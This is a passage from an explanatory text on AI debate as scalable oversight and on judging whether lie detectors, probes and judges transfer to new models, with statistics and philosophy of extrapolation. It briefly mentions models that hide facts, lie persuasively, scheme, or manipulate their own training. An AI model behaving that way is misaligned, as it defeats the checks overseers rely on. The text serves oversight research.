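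The baseline can also determine whether a benefit appears to transfer. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) compared debate with ordinary consultancy and with double consultancy, in which the judge hears a separate consultant for each answer. Debate beat ordinary consultancy by 9.0 points on both easy questions (82.5% against 73.5%) and hard ones (65.7% against 56.7%). It beat double consultancy by only 0.3 points on easy questions and 3.7 on hard ones. The benefit of debate therefore transfers fully from easy to hard questions when the baseline is ordinary consultancy, but there is hardly any benefit on easy questions to transfer when the baseline is double consultancy.

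In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had strong language models debate while weaker models or people judged, again with the story hidden from the judges. Debate helped both kinds of judge, and human judges were up to 88% accurate. But the advantage shrank when the judge could read the story, which suggests that some of the benefit came from the debaters finding evidence for the judge.

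In the same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues extended the test to mathematics, code, logic and questions about images, where the judge could see the whole problem. Debate's gains over consultancy were smaller, and it did little better than letting the judge answer alone. It could lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

| Year | Debaters | Judges | Judge's access to the material | Baseline | Effect of debate |
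|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Hired writers, one argument each | Crowdworkers | Whole story for 90 seconds | No arguments | No clear effect |
| 2022 | Hired writers, with counter-arguments | Selected freelancers | Whole story for up to five minutes | No arguments | No significant effect |
| 2023 | Mostly experienced human debaters | People | Quotations only | Consultancy | +10 points |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | People | Quotations only | Consultancy | No difference |
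| 2024 | Strong language models | Weaker models and people | Quotations only | Consultancy | Improvement |
| 2024 | Strong language models | Weaker models | Whole problem | Consultancy | Smaller improvement |

The AI debaters in these experiments were much less capable than current models, but the results still show that the effect of debate depends on a combination of conditions. Hiding the story helped when the debaters were skilled people but not when they were GPT-4.

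### Five pairings on code and logic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) examines when debate helps a judge that can see everything. One model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its answer. A second copy of the model, the critic, decides whether it agrees and explains why. A weaker model then judges whether the answer is correct. The baseline, consultancy, is the same but has no critic. It is a fairer baseline than in earlier studies because the proposer never has to defend an answer assigned by someone else.

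The problems came from 976 programming tasks and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which a solver must infer a pattern from examples and draw the next grid. An answer counted as correct if it passed hidden tests or matched the exact grid. The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often a judge that reached the right verdict had checked the answer for itself.

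| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in points of macro-F1 (95% interval) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100% | 100% |
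| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67% | 53% |

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps if two conditions hold. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Both conditions held in the three pairings that gained from debate, and the judge's score with a critic came within 3 points of the critic's own. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge or slightly worse, and the judge did less checking with a critic than without one.

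Whether a pairing gained depended on whether the critic was better than the judge. The simpler explanation, that debaters are better at checking answers than at producing them, does not fit because this was true of every debater, including those in the two pairings that gained nothing.

This evidence has several weaknesses. Neither condition held in either unsuccessful pairing, so it is unclear whether a good critic would help a judge that doesn't check. The researchers found the pattern in the same five pairings they use to support it, and the pairings that gained were also the most capable ones. No pairing was tested on both tasks, so the difference in average gain, about 15 points on logic and 5 on code, could reflect the models instead of the tasks. Elasky and colleagues call the condition a hypothesis.

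Their best evidence for the first condition comes from changing the judge while keeping the transcripts the same. They replaced Qwen3.5-35B with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters. They also tried simpler instructions, which no longer told the judge to distrust the proposer and work through its own check. Together, the two changes give a real two-by-two table of the gain from debate:

| | Original instructions | Simpler instructions |
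|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B as judge | 14.0 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B as judge | 3.3 | 1.9 |

The simpler instructions alone reduced debate's gain over consultancy by 6.7 points, and the stronger judge alone reduced it by 10.7. If those losses had added up, debate would have done 3.4 points worse than consultancy when both changed. It still did 1.9 points better, so adding the separate losses overestimated the combined loss here. The gains are too imprecise to estimate the size of this interaction precisely, but the underlying scores suggest why it occurred. Debate scored between 0.83 and 0.85 in all four cases. Consultancy rose from 0.69 to between 0.77 and 0.82 with either change or both, so after one change there was little room for the other to raise its score further.

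Judges that saw only the critic's first message did about as well as judges that read the whole debate, so the back-and-forth contributed almost nothing. The 2022 experiments had added counter-arguments in case judges needed them, but in this study a single independent check was enough. The benefit also didn't come simply from more computing. On code, a second consultant did not significantly help the Qwen3.5-35B judge, and it lowered the Qwen3-4B judge's score by 5.6 points.

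The two conditions might also explain some of the earlier results. Debaters who have read a hidden story know far more than the judge, and the judge can trust verified quotations without much checking. If the judge can read the story too, the debaters have less of an advantage. But Elasky and colleagues warn that their measure doesn't apply straightforwardly to debates in which researchers assign each side an answer.

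### Predicting the gain for a sixth pairing

The five gains average 9.0 points. If the pairings are treated as fixed, the standard error of the mean is about 1.4 points, which comes from the limited number of problems. Treating them as random raises it to 3.4, because the gains have a standard deviation of 7.7. The 95% confidence interval for the population mean is then about −1 to 19, which narrowly includes zero even though three of the pairings show clear gains.

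A company with a different debater and judge needs a prediction interval. For one new draw from a normal distribution, with *n* results so far, this is

mean ± *t* × standard deviation × √(1 + 1/*n*)

With five results, *t* has four degrees of freedom and equals 2.78. The interval is 9.0 ± 2.78 × 7.7 × √1.2, or roughly −14 to 32 points. The formula from Higgins and colleagues uses a larger multiplier but, because it removes the sampling error in each gain, a smaller variance. It gives about −16 to 34 points.

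The calculation assumes that the gains are independent and normally distributed and that the new pairing comes from the same population. None of these assumptions is safe. The five gains don't look normally distributed, because they form two clusters, one around 15 and one around zero. Qwen3.5-35B is the judge in one pairing and a debater in another, so the gains may not be independent. The researchers also picked the models deliberately, so the pairings are not a random sample. No pairing came close to losing 14 points, and the interval extends that far mainly because five results are too few to estimate precisely how much gains vary.

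The choice of instructions adds further uncertainty. Elasky and colleagues consider 7.3 points the more robust estimate for the first pairing, and using it lowers the mean from 9.0 to 7.6.

If the proposed condition is right, a company could estimate its gain from debate more precisely than this interval does. Before adopting debate, it would test the critic and the judge on its own problems, using answers it already knows to be right or wrong. A good critic and a judge that checks would suggest a gain nearer 15 points than zero, although only three pairings support that figure.

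### Human and AI judges of the same debates

In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues compared different kinds of judge in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific topics such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair over three rounds, each defending one statement. Each judge chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards.

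In the main experiment, 92 people improved significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = 0.028). Another 80 people read a consultancy and went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% (*p* = 0.044) and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (*p* = 0.068). The other three commercial models changed by no more than about 3 points, none of them significantly.

The paper's title suggests that the benefit is specific to people, but the judges had very different starting points. A judge who is already right 85% of the time has few errors to correct and many right answers to lose. Converting the published percentages into counts shows what happened to each kind of answer:

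| Judge | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 (35.2%) | 4 of 38 (10.5%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 13 of 30 (43.3%) | 2 of 168 (1.2%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 5 of 28 (17.9%) | 17 of 162 (10.5%) |

GPT-5.2 corrected a larger share of its errors than people did and abandoned far fewer right answers. Claude Sonnet 4 abandoned right answers at the same rate as people but corrected wrong ones at about half their rate. If people had started at 85.3% accuracy and kept their two rates, their accuracy would have fallen by about 4 points. If Claude had started at 41.3% and kept its rates, its accuracy would have risen by about 6 points. Changing only the starting accuracy would therefore reverse the direction of both results. The rates might not stay the same, though, because the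 few questions a well-informed judge gets wrong may be unusually hard.

A significant change for one judge and a non-significant change for another doesn't show that the two changes differ, so the gains have to be compared directly. People in the main experiment gained 16.3 points and GPT-5.2 gained 5.6, a difference of about two standard errors. But people in two other parts of the study also read debates and answered again before any discussion, and they gained 11.0 and 3.8 points. Across all 324 people, the average gain was 10.2 points, with a standard error of 2.8.

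That larger sample strengthens the evidence that people benefit, but it weakens the evidence that they gain more than GPT-5.2. The difference is now 4.6 points, with a standard error of 3.4, and chance could easily explain it. People gained clearly more than Claude Sonnet 4, however. The AI judges' standard errors are probably too small, because each model judged most questions twice, with the arguments in a different order each time.

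Carro and colleagues also lowered the AI judges' starting accuracy by instructing them to hold a true or a false general belief about each topic. All five commercial models then started between 50% and 54%. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 9.9 points and GPT-4o gained 7.1, both significantly, while the other three hardly changed. Gemini's gain is close to the average gain for people, so a benefit of that size is not unique to human judges. However, a model playing someone with a false belief may respond to the instruction as much as to the debate, which Carro and colleagues list as a limitation.

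The case against AI judges is stronger for small models. Without instructed beliefs, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B lost between 10 and 25 points of accuracy after reading debates, although only Gemma's loss was significant. The order of the arguments explains much of this. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second, compared with 67.7% and 27.3% for Gemma. Any judge with such a strong bias toward the first argument, human or AI, would judge debates badly.

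Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit transfers to related questions. 89 people read a debate about one question and then answered another on the same topic. They were right 50.6% of the time on the question before the debate and 58.4% on the question after it. The reported *p*-value, from a test of the final accuracy against the 50% expected from guessing, is 1.0 after correction for the number of tests. Without the correction it would be about 0.14, which is still weak evidence.

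The main argument for transfer is that people who answered a new question had similar final accuracy to people who answered the question they had read about (57.6%). But the experiment was too small to show whether the benefit transfers. The 95% interval for the difference between the two groups runs from −15 to +13 points, so the benefit could have disappeared entirely on the new questions.

### A study in which AI judges did better

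An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), reached nearly the opposite conclusion about AI judges. Two copies of GPT-4o debated claims about COVID-19, using web pages as evidence. Human judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancies. GPT-4o reached 69.8% as a judge after debates, about the same as people. It reached 77.3% when given the human participants' backgrounds and beliefs, and 78.5% when the debaters had this information too. Every type of judge was more accurate after debate than after consultancy.

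These figures compare final accuracy, so the AI judges may have known more to begin with. The two studies agree on final accuracy. In the later study, Claude Sonnet 4 was still about 21 points more accurate than people after the debate had lowered its accuracy. The studies appear to conflict because one emphasizes the judges' final accuracy and the other emphasizes how much their accuracy changed.

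Qwen2.5 7B was a judge in both studies. With COVID-19 claims, it was right 70.7% of the time after debates, 19 percentage points more than after consultancies. With the scientific statements, its accuracy fell from 68.2% to 58.6%. The topics, debaters, evidence and baseline all differed between the studies, so either study alone would have given a misleading picture of how well this model judges debates.

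The human results from Rahman and colleagues also need some caution. For the debate phase, they chose 51 of the 68 people from the consultancy phase, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well, and who by then had more practice. Their accuracy before the debates was only 1.8 points higher than in the consultancy phase, but people who engage more carefully may learn more from a debate.

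A fairer comparison of human and AI judges would use the same transcripts for both, on questions where they start at about the same accuracy, and test the difference between their gains. If answers change as often as they did among the 324 people, detecting a 10-point difference in gains with 80% power would take about 390 independent judgements from each kind of judge, and detecting a 5-point difference would take about 1,500.

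## What passing or failing a transfer test establishes

A company that has read every debate study described so far still has to decide whether debate will work with its own models, questions and judges, which none of those studies tested. Khosrowi (2021), in *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?*, divides this kind of inference into a result in one population, assumptions about how a second population compares with the first, and a conclusion about the second. The assumptions need their own evidence, and a more ambitious conclusion needs stronger assumptions.

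Researchers often don't state the assumptions under which a result would generalize. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, suggest that this is because stating them invites criticism, whereas listing reasons the result might not generalize looks prudent.

### Five premises

Suppose a lie detector has passed transfer tests on six models in three domains, and a bank wants to use it on the model that answers its customers. The bank can infer from the passes that the detector will work if it accepts five premises:

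1. The tested settings resemble the bank's in every respect that affects the detector.
2. The tests are independent enough to count as separate pieces of evidence.
3. The yardstick in each test correctly identified the lies.
4. Nobody used the results of these tests to choose or tune the detector.
5. The bank's setting lies within the range of the settings tested.

Two settings can look alike and still differ in something the method relies on. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that looked for hip fractures in X-rays and had an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients of similar age, weight and pain, this fell to 0.67. When they also matched details such as scanner model and order priority, it fell to 0.52, close to chance. Most of the program's apparent skill came from who the patients were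 and how the hospital handled them, so it could have passed a test at any other hospital with similar patients and routines.

Evidence about how a method works therefore supports the resemblance premise better than a general likeness between settings does. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) studied one small mechanism, a set of components that attend to the previous word fragment, in Pythia models of four sizes, each trained from several random starting points. The mechanism developed similarly in all the models, though earlier and more strongly in the larger ones. Its position in the network was less consistent. A probe fixed to one position might therefore fail on a new model that has the same mechanism somewhere else, while a procedure that searches for the mechanism might succeed.

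A run of passes is stronger evidence when the tests are independent. If ten settings are a random sample and the detector passes in all of them, the bank can rule out a failure rate above 26% with 95% confidence. If the ten tests were bound to pass or fail together, they would count as one test, which rules out only failure rates above 95%. Independence is more plausible when the tests use different laboratories, datasets and model developers, and less plausible when models or judges make correlated errors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes a hypothetical in which ten papers each give evidence that a new model is not scheming. If all ten assume the same theory of how models come to behave as they do, and the theory is wrong, the combined evidence is much weaker than it looks. In medicine, *Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic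 Health Record Data* found that researchers often tested models outside the original dataset but in similar hospitals or related health systems.

If the reference standard is faulty, a pass shows only that the method agrees with it. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study in which seven expert radiologists looked for pneumonia in 100 chest X-rays and all agreed on only 52. A program could pass when scored against one of these experts and fail against another. A second reference standard that works differently, such as a laboratory test, makes the premise more credible. The bank also needs the reference standard to be valid in each setting, since a good source of labels for one model can be a poor one for another, as the false confessions from Llama 3.3 70B showed.

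Trying many methods and keeping the ones that pass can select a method that doesn't work. If a useless detector has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, and a team tries 20 of them, at least one will pass 64% of the time. The best protection is to fix the method and the criteria beforehand. *CyberCane* (2026), a study of phishing detection, set its thresholds using only legitimate mail from the original source. It also kept a dated log that stated, before each experiment, the success criterion and how each outcome would be interpreted. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) went further and never opened its final test files, because its method for spotting unfamiliar images missed two of its three criteria on validation data. Those files can still provide a fair test of a later version.

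Selective publication has the same effect as selective tuning. Van Calster and colleagues question whether journals should require an external validation for every new prediction model, because researchers may respond by reporting one setting where the result was favourable.

The range premise can fail even when the target is the same kind of thing as the tested cases. A bank's model may be more capable than all six tested models. Or it may be within the range on every factor separately but combine them in a way nobody has tested, which matters if the factors interact as they do in debate. Performance can also vary widely within the range. When researchers tested a model on 24 groups of hospital patients with COVID-19 from 16 countries, its average AUROC for predicting death was 0.77, but the 95% prediction interval for a new group ran from 0.63 to 0.87.

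### The extrapolator's circle

One objection to the resemblance premise is what the philosopher Daniel Steel, in the 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*, called the extrapolator's circle. Researchers extrapolate because they can't study the target directly. But to know that the target is similar enough, they seem to need to know how the cause works there, which would make extrapolation unnecessary. For example, the bank would have to collect some of its model's lies to find out whether they resemble the lies in the tests, and it could then test the detector on them directly.

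Steel replies that researchers can compare the mechanism at a few informative stages without knowing all of it. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* reviews the main example, which concerns aflatoxins, poisons produced by mould. Aflatoxins cause cancer in rats, but researchers had not found the same effect in mice, and deliberately giving aflatoxins to people would be unethical. Researchers therefore compared how the three species break the poison down. The first phase was similar in all three. In the second, mice made the poison harmless very effectively, while rats and humans did not. The rat was therefore the better guide to humans, a conclusion researchers could reach partly from human cells in a laboratory.

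Steel recommends looking at late stages that every effect has to pass through. If a change in the cause reaches such a stage in both species, any differences at earlier stages can't have blocked it, so researchers don't have to examine them. *Models and mechanisms*, which also proposes this approach, requires any account of extrapolation from animals to work both when the animal and human differ in relevant ways and when researchers know little about the human case.

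Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, objects that the aflatoxin case was unusually favourable. People had already eaten the poison and some had developed cancer, so the question was what had caused it. Policymakers more often want to predict the effect of something that hasn't happened yet. For example, giving out bed nets reduces malaria only if people hang them over their beds, and in some places people have used them for fishing. If nobody in a region has received a net, there are no local data on how people would use one. Handing out some nets there would answer the original question directly and make extrapolation unnecessary, which is the same circle as before. Khosrowi suggests testing parts of the mechanism, such as whether the insecticide kills local mosquitoes, and asking residents how they would use a net, although their answers may be unreliable.

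If the target model exists, people who test AI systems can run a copy of it on test questions without affecting anyone, which is an advantage over Khosrowi's policymakers. This lets them check one stage of the mechanism with little effort, as when researchers measure an untrained model's accuracy in a new domain before relying on its predictions there. They can't make this check on a model that nobody has built yet, just as the policymakers can't make theirs before anyone has received a net.

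### Recomputing a result for a new population

Sometimes researchers know that two populations differ and can correct for it. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine a randomized trial in Los Angeles whose results officials want to apply to New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment has the same effect on people of a given age in both cities, the officials can take the effect for each age group in Los Angeles and weight it by that group's share of New York's population:

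effect in the new population = Σ (effect in group *z* × share of group *z* in the new population)

Suppose debate adds 12 percentage points to a judge's accuracy on questions where the judge can check the evidence and 2 points on questions where it can't. In a study where 80% of the questions are checkable, the average gain is 10 points. A law firm with only 30% checkable questions should expect a gain of 5 points (0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 2).

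Whether this is valid depends on why the populations differ. Pearl and Bareinboim represent the reasons in a selection diagram, which starts as an ordinary causal diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. They then add a marker, *S*, with an arrow to every variable whose causes might work differently in the two populations. In the debate example, an *S* points to the mix of questions but not to the judge's accuracy, because we assume that debate helps as much with a checkable question at the law firm as it did in the study. If the firm's debaters are more persuasive liars, an *S* must point to accuracy too. The firm then can't calculate its gain from the study's results and has to collect evidence about accuracy in its own setting.

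Using a proxy for the real cause can make the correction wrong. Suppose the study recorded the length of each question instead of whether it was checkable, and the firm's questions are longer. If they are longer only because of standard legal wording, the original 10 points still applies. If they are longer because they cover matters the judge can't check, 10 points is too high. Researchers can't distinguish the two cases from length alone, so they need to know why the questions are longer.

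The calculation also changes if debate affects the variable used for weighting. One such variable is how often judges check claims. In the study by Elasky and colleagues, one judge checked far less often with debate than with consultancy. The law firm would need to know how often its judges check claims when reading debates, because a rate from consultancies could be much too high.

Pearl and Bareinboim call a result transportable if the diagram and the available data are enough to determine it in the new population. To test this, they use rules for rewriting expressions about interventions. They try to reach an expression in which whatever differs between the populations appears only in quantities that people can learn by observing the new population, without another experiment. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) presents a procedure that decides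 whether a result is transportable for any such diagram. If an *S* points to every variable, the experiment in the first population doesn't help determine the result in the second.

The mathematics doesn't establish that the diagram is right. Khosrowi distinguishes three ways populations can differ: in the mix of cases, in how strongly one variable affects another, and in which variables affect which. Reweighting for the mix works only if the populations are alike in the other two ways. Extra lessons might make schooling more effective in one place by letting pupils review what they learned, but less effective in another, where classmates look down on pupils who need help. Adjusting for the number of pupils who take extra lessons would then make the prediction for the second place worse.

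### When varied evidence confirms less

Two passes on different benchmarks are not always better evidence than two passes on the same one. Bovens and Hartmann proved this in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, using a model in which an instrument is either fully reliable or gives random results, and nobody knows which.

Suppose a benchmark has a 20% chance of being reliable. A reliable benchmark passes every detector that works and no others, while an unreliable one passes any detector at random 20% of the time. A detector that works then has a 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2², or 0.232, chance of passing the same benchmark twice. A detector that doesn't work can pass twice only if the benchmark is unreliable, which has a 0.8 × 0.2², or 0.032, chance of happening. Two passes are therefore 7.25 times as likely if the detector works.

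With two separate benchmarks, the chance of each pass is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.36, if the detector works, and 0.16 if it doesn't. Passing both is therefore (0.36 / 0.16)², or 5.06, times as likely if the detector works. Someone who first gave the detector a 10% chance of working would raise that to 45% after two passes on one benchmark, but only to 36% after one pass on each of two. An unreliable benchmark rarely gives two passes in a row, so a second pass on the same benchmark is also evidence that the benchmark is reliable, while a pass on another benchmark provides no such evidence about the first.

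If *r* is the chance that a benchmark is reliable and *a* is the chance that an unreliable one gives a pass, two benchmarks are better when

2(1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) < 1

Passes on different benchmarks are always stronger evidence for a result than repeated passes on one benchmark, provided each benchmark is at least as likely to be reliable as not. Repetition is stronger evidence only when the benchmarks are thought more likely to be unreliable than reliable, and an unreliable benchmark would seldom give a pass.

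Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, assume that an unreliable source is biased, always erring in the same direction, and reject the assumption that its results are random. In the example, an unreliable benchmark that gives one pass will then give another, so a second pass on the same benchmark adds nothing and the ratio stays at 2.25. Passes on two different benchmarks still give 5.06. This version fits most transfer tests better, because a wrong answer key or a pattern that gives away the lies remains when someone runs the benchmark again.

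Claveau and Grenier also found that testing more consequences of a claim can be worse than testing one of them twice. Suppose the claim is that a detector works in most domains. If the claim is true, the detector has an 80% chance of working in any particular hard domain, and if it is false, the detector never works in one. Each laboratory is 90% likely to be reliable, and an unreliable laboratory is equally likely to be biased towards a pass or a failure. If two laboratories report a pass in the same hard domain, their reports are 289 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If they report passes in two different hard domains, their reports are only 237 times as likely. Repeating the test is better here because one genuine success would prove the claim, and a second pass in the same domain helps confirm that the first was genuine.

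Claveau and Grenier's formulas give a different result for universal claims. If a claim implies that the detector will work in every domain, passing in two domains always confirms it more than passing twice in one. They conclude that the preference for varied evidence is at best a rule of thumb. It is a fairly good one for transfer tests, because benchmark errors tend to be systematic.

### Targets nobody can check

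The bank could eventually check some of its model's replies by hand. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* discusses tasks where even experts can't be trusted to recognize a right answer, such as judging from many experiments whether a very capable AI system is safe. Researchers can test a method on a similar task with known answers, but they can't measure whether its success carries over, because that would require grading answers to the real task. They also can't rely on learning from mistakes, since wrongly approving a dangerous system could cause a catastrophe before anyone noticed.

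A partial check is still possible when no expert can identify the right answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) considers questions that cross several specialities, where an expert can still say that one option is wrong. These judgements can be used to estimate a model's accuracy. Suppose each question has four options, and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. If the model's answer is right, the expert will never rule it out, and if it's wrong, the expert will rule it out a third of the time. So if experts rule out the model's answer on 10% of questions, the model must be wrong on about 30%. This works only if the experts are right about their own fields and every wrong answer is equally likely to be ruled out. In particular, no expert would catch a mistake that falls outside every speciality.

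Researchers can also imitate the problem of overseeing a more capable system while keeping the answers available. They can use tasks that specialists can mark but the overseers in the experiment can't, or completed research that is too recent for the model to have learned the results. These tests don't meet the range premise, however, because the gap between a novice and an expert may be unlike the gap between the best experts and a system more capable than any of them.

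Passing transfer tests elsewhere supports a claim about a target with unknown answers only through an assumption about why the method works. The argument is that the method works whenever some condition holds, and that the condition holds in the target. Tests with known answers can support the first step, but researchers have to show that the condition holds in the target without knowing the answers there.

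Checking a result directly may support a stronger inference than a long list of successes. Passes in 31 out of 31 randomly chosen settings are compatible with a failure rate of up to 9%, and they are weak evidence about a new kind of setting. But if an AI system finds two factors of a 300-digit number by a method nobody understands, a computer can multiply them in a fraction of a second to show whether they are right. This check is equally reliable however capable the system is, because it depends on arithmetic and not on following the system's reasoning.

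Few verification methods have such a clear condition. For debate, researchers can only partly measure the two proposed conditions on a target whose answers they can't check. They can read transcripts to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims, but they need known answers to measure the critic's advantage over the judge. They would have to measure that advantage on easier questions and assume it persists on harder ones.

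A mechanism can also stop working as systems become more capable. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the example of a model that learns to manipulate its own training. All earlier results that assumed such manipulation was impossible would lose their support at once.

### Finding out why a transfer failed

A prediction that a method will work in a new setting depends on other assumptions as well, including that the labels are right and the team has adapted the method properly. If the method does badly, at least one assumption is wrong, but the result alone doesn't show which. A team can narrow down the cause with a series of checks:

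| Check | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Run the method again in the original setting, using the new code | The old result doesn't return | A bug or an undisclosed change to the model |
| Calculate a confidence interval for the drop | It includes both no drop and a serious one | Too little data |
| Have someone relabel a random sample without seeing the method's verdicts | Many labels change, and the score recovers | Bad labels |
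| Keep the scores and reset the threshold, then test on fresh cases | Performance recovers | A misplaced threshold |
| Retrain the method on plenty of labelled cases from the new setting, then test on fresh ones | Performance recovers | Poor adaptation |
| Try a different method on the same cases | It succeeds where the retrained method failed | The original method |

The sample for relabelling should include cases where the method and the labels agree, because rechecking only disagreements will find only corrections that favour the method. If the last check fails too, the cause remains unknown. The labels may be wrong in a way nobody has noticed, or the material may lack the information that any method would need.

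Suppose a detector has a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on lies about geography. On medical questions, it flags six of 40 lies and two of 40 honest replies, for a balanced accuracy of 0.55. The standard error is about 0.03, so chance can't explain the drop. A doctor finds that eight of the lies the detector missed were honest mistakes, but correcting these labels raises balanced accuracy only to 0.57. The AUROC is 0.80, so the detector's scores still separate lies from honest replies fairly well. Resetting the threshold on other medical replies raises balanced accuracy to 0.72, and retraining on medical lies raises it to 0.83, close enough to the original result that chance could explain the difference.

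Half of the 0.30 loss therefore came from the threshold, and most of the rest came from the detector's parameters. The recipe itself transferred, so reporting only the frozen detector's 0.55 would have been accurate for that detector but misleading about the approach.

Thresholds are worth checking early because they often fail first. In the leave-one-dataset-out tests in *When Benchmarks Lie*, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. Similarly, in medicine, EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, ranked patients by risk about equally well throughout an 11-year period in Britain and Ireland. But over that period its predicted death rate rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while the actual rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%.

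Resetting the threshold can give any detector, even a useless one, a chosen false alarm rate, so a team has to check how many true cases it then catches. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) compared probes for unsafe prompts after setting each one to flag about 5% of safe prompts from the new setting. One type of probe caught 81.1% of unsafe prompts when carried over from another model, close to the 86.0% it caught when trained on the new model. Another type caught only 50.7% even with its threshold reset, so its weakness was not just a misplaced threshold.

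A probe can also rank requests correctly within matched pairs when no single threshold works well across all the pairs. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), a study of probes for harmful requests, separates ranking within pairs from accuracy at a single threshold. Suppose a probe scores three harmful requests 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and their harmless counterparts 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1. It ranks every pair correctly, but no single threshold achieves a balanced accuracy above 0.67. To check whether a usable threshold exists, the study chooses one on some of the pairs and tests it on the others, without changing the probe.

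A model may score lower in a new setting because the cases there are harder to tell apart. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of 104 models for predicting heart disease, in which the median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64 in new data. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised it to 0.68. About a third of the drop therefore came from the new patients being more alike, which makes them harder for any model to distinguish.

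Too little data is a common cause of unclear results. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller category. According to *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records*, 46% of the 78 validation studies in one review had fewer than 100. A lie detection study with 40 lies would also have too few, although it could still detect a drop as large as the one in the example.

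Testing transfer in both directions can also help show whether a model uses different mechanisms for two versions of a task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) looks for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a task, and tests whether a circuit found on one version of a task explains the model's behaviour on another. Transfer fails only if the circuit does worse than one found on the second version, by more than the estimated noise. Failure in one direction could mean that one circuit is less complete, but the researchers treat failure in both directions as evidence that the two versions may rely on different mechanisms. They found seven pairs that failed in both directions, though the circuits in each pair still overlapped substantially.

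### When one failure is enough

A single counterexample refutes a universal claim. Suppose a company says its frozen detector catches at least 80% of lies by any language model while flagging at most 1% of honest replies. One model where it catches only 10 of 200 lies refutes that claim, provided the labels are right, the code still works in the original setting, and the result holds up on fresh replies. The company can't blame the threshold, because its claim included the threshold.

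Activation probes failed on models trained to hide a fact about themselves, which refutes the claim that the probes catch every kind of lie, but not the narrower claim that they catch lies told on instruction. The disappointing trial on Claude Sonnet 4 refutes even less, because several parts of the setting changed at once.

A claim about what usually happens can be true even if some transfer tests fail. If a method works in 90% of settings, there is a 65% chance of at least one failure in ten independent tests. Five failures in ten would be strong evidence against the 90% figure, since the chance of five or more would be only about 0.2% if it were correct.

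Supporters of a method can nearly always blame a failed test on something other than the method. *A falsificationist treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* proposes planning a series of tests that vary the background assumptions, to see whether the method's success depends on one of them. It also judges later changes to the theory by whether they are progressive, which roughly means that they predict something new. Suppose supporters say that a probe failed because it read the wrong layer of the model. Their explanation gains some support if they then name the right layer for the next model in advance and the probe works there, but not if they can find the right layer only after seeing each result.

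### Wording a claim to match the evidence

A result too narrow to support a general claim can still support a more modest one. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that the further a claim goes beyond what researchers measured, the stronger its justification has to be. Under a checklist proposed in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, a report that a model behaved in a certain way at one time is only an existence proof, while a claim that it can be expected to do so again, or that it has a certain trait, is a general claim.

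Van Calster and colleagues advise against calling any prediction model "externally valid", because good results in one place don't guarantee good results in another. Calling a lie detector or a judge "validated" has the same problem. The results in the wordings below are invented, except in the debate example with the prediction interval, which repeats the earlier calculation.

| Evidence | Wording it supports |
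|---|---|
| One test on one model | "In March 2026, the detector caught 90 of 100 lies that Llama 3.3 70B told about geography." |
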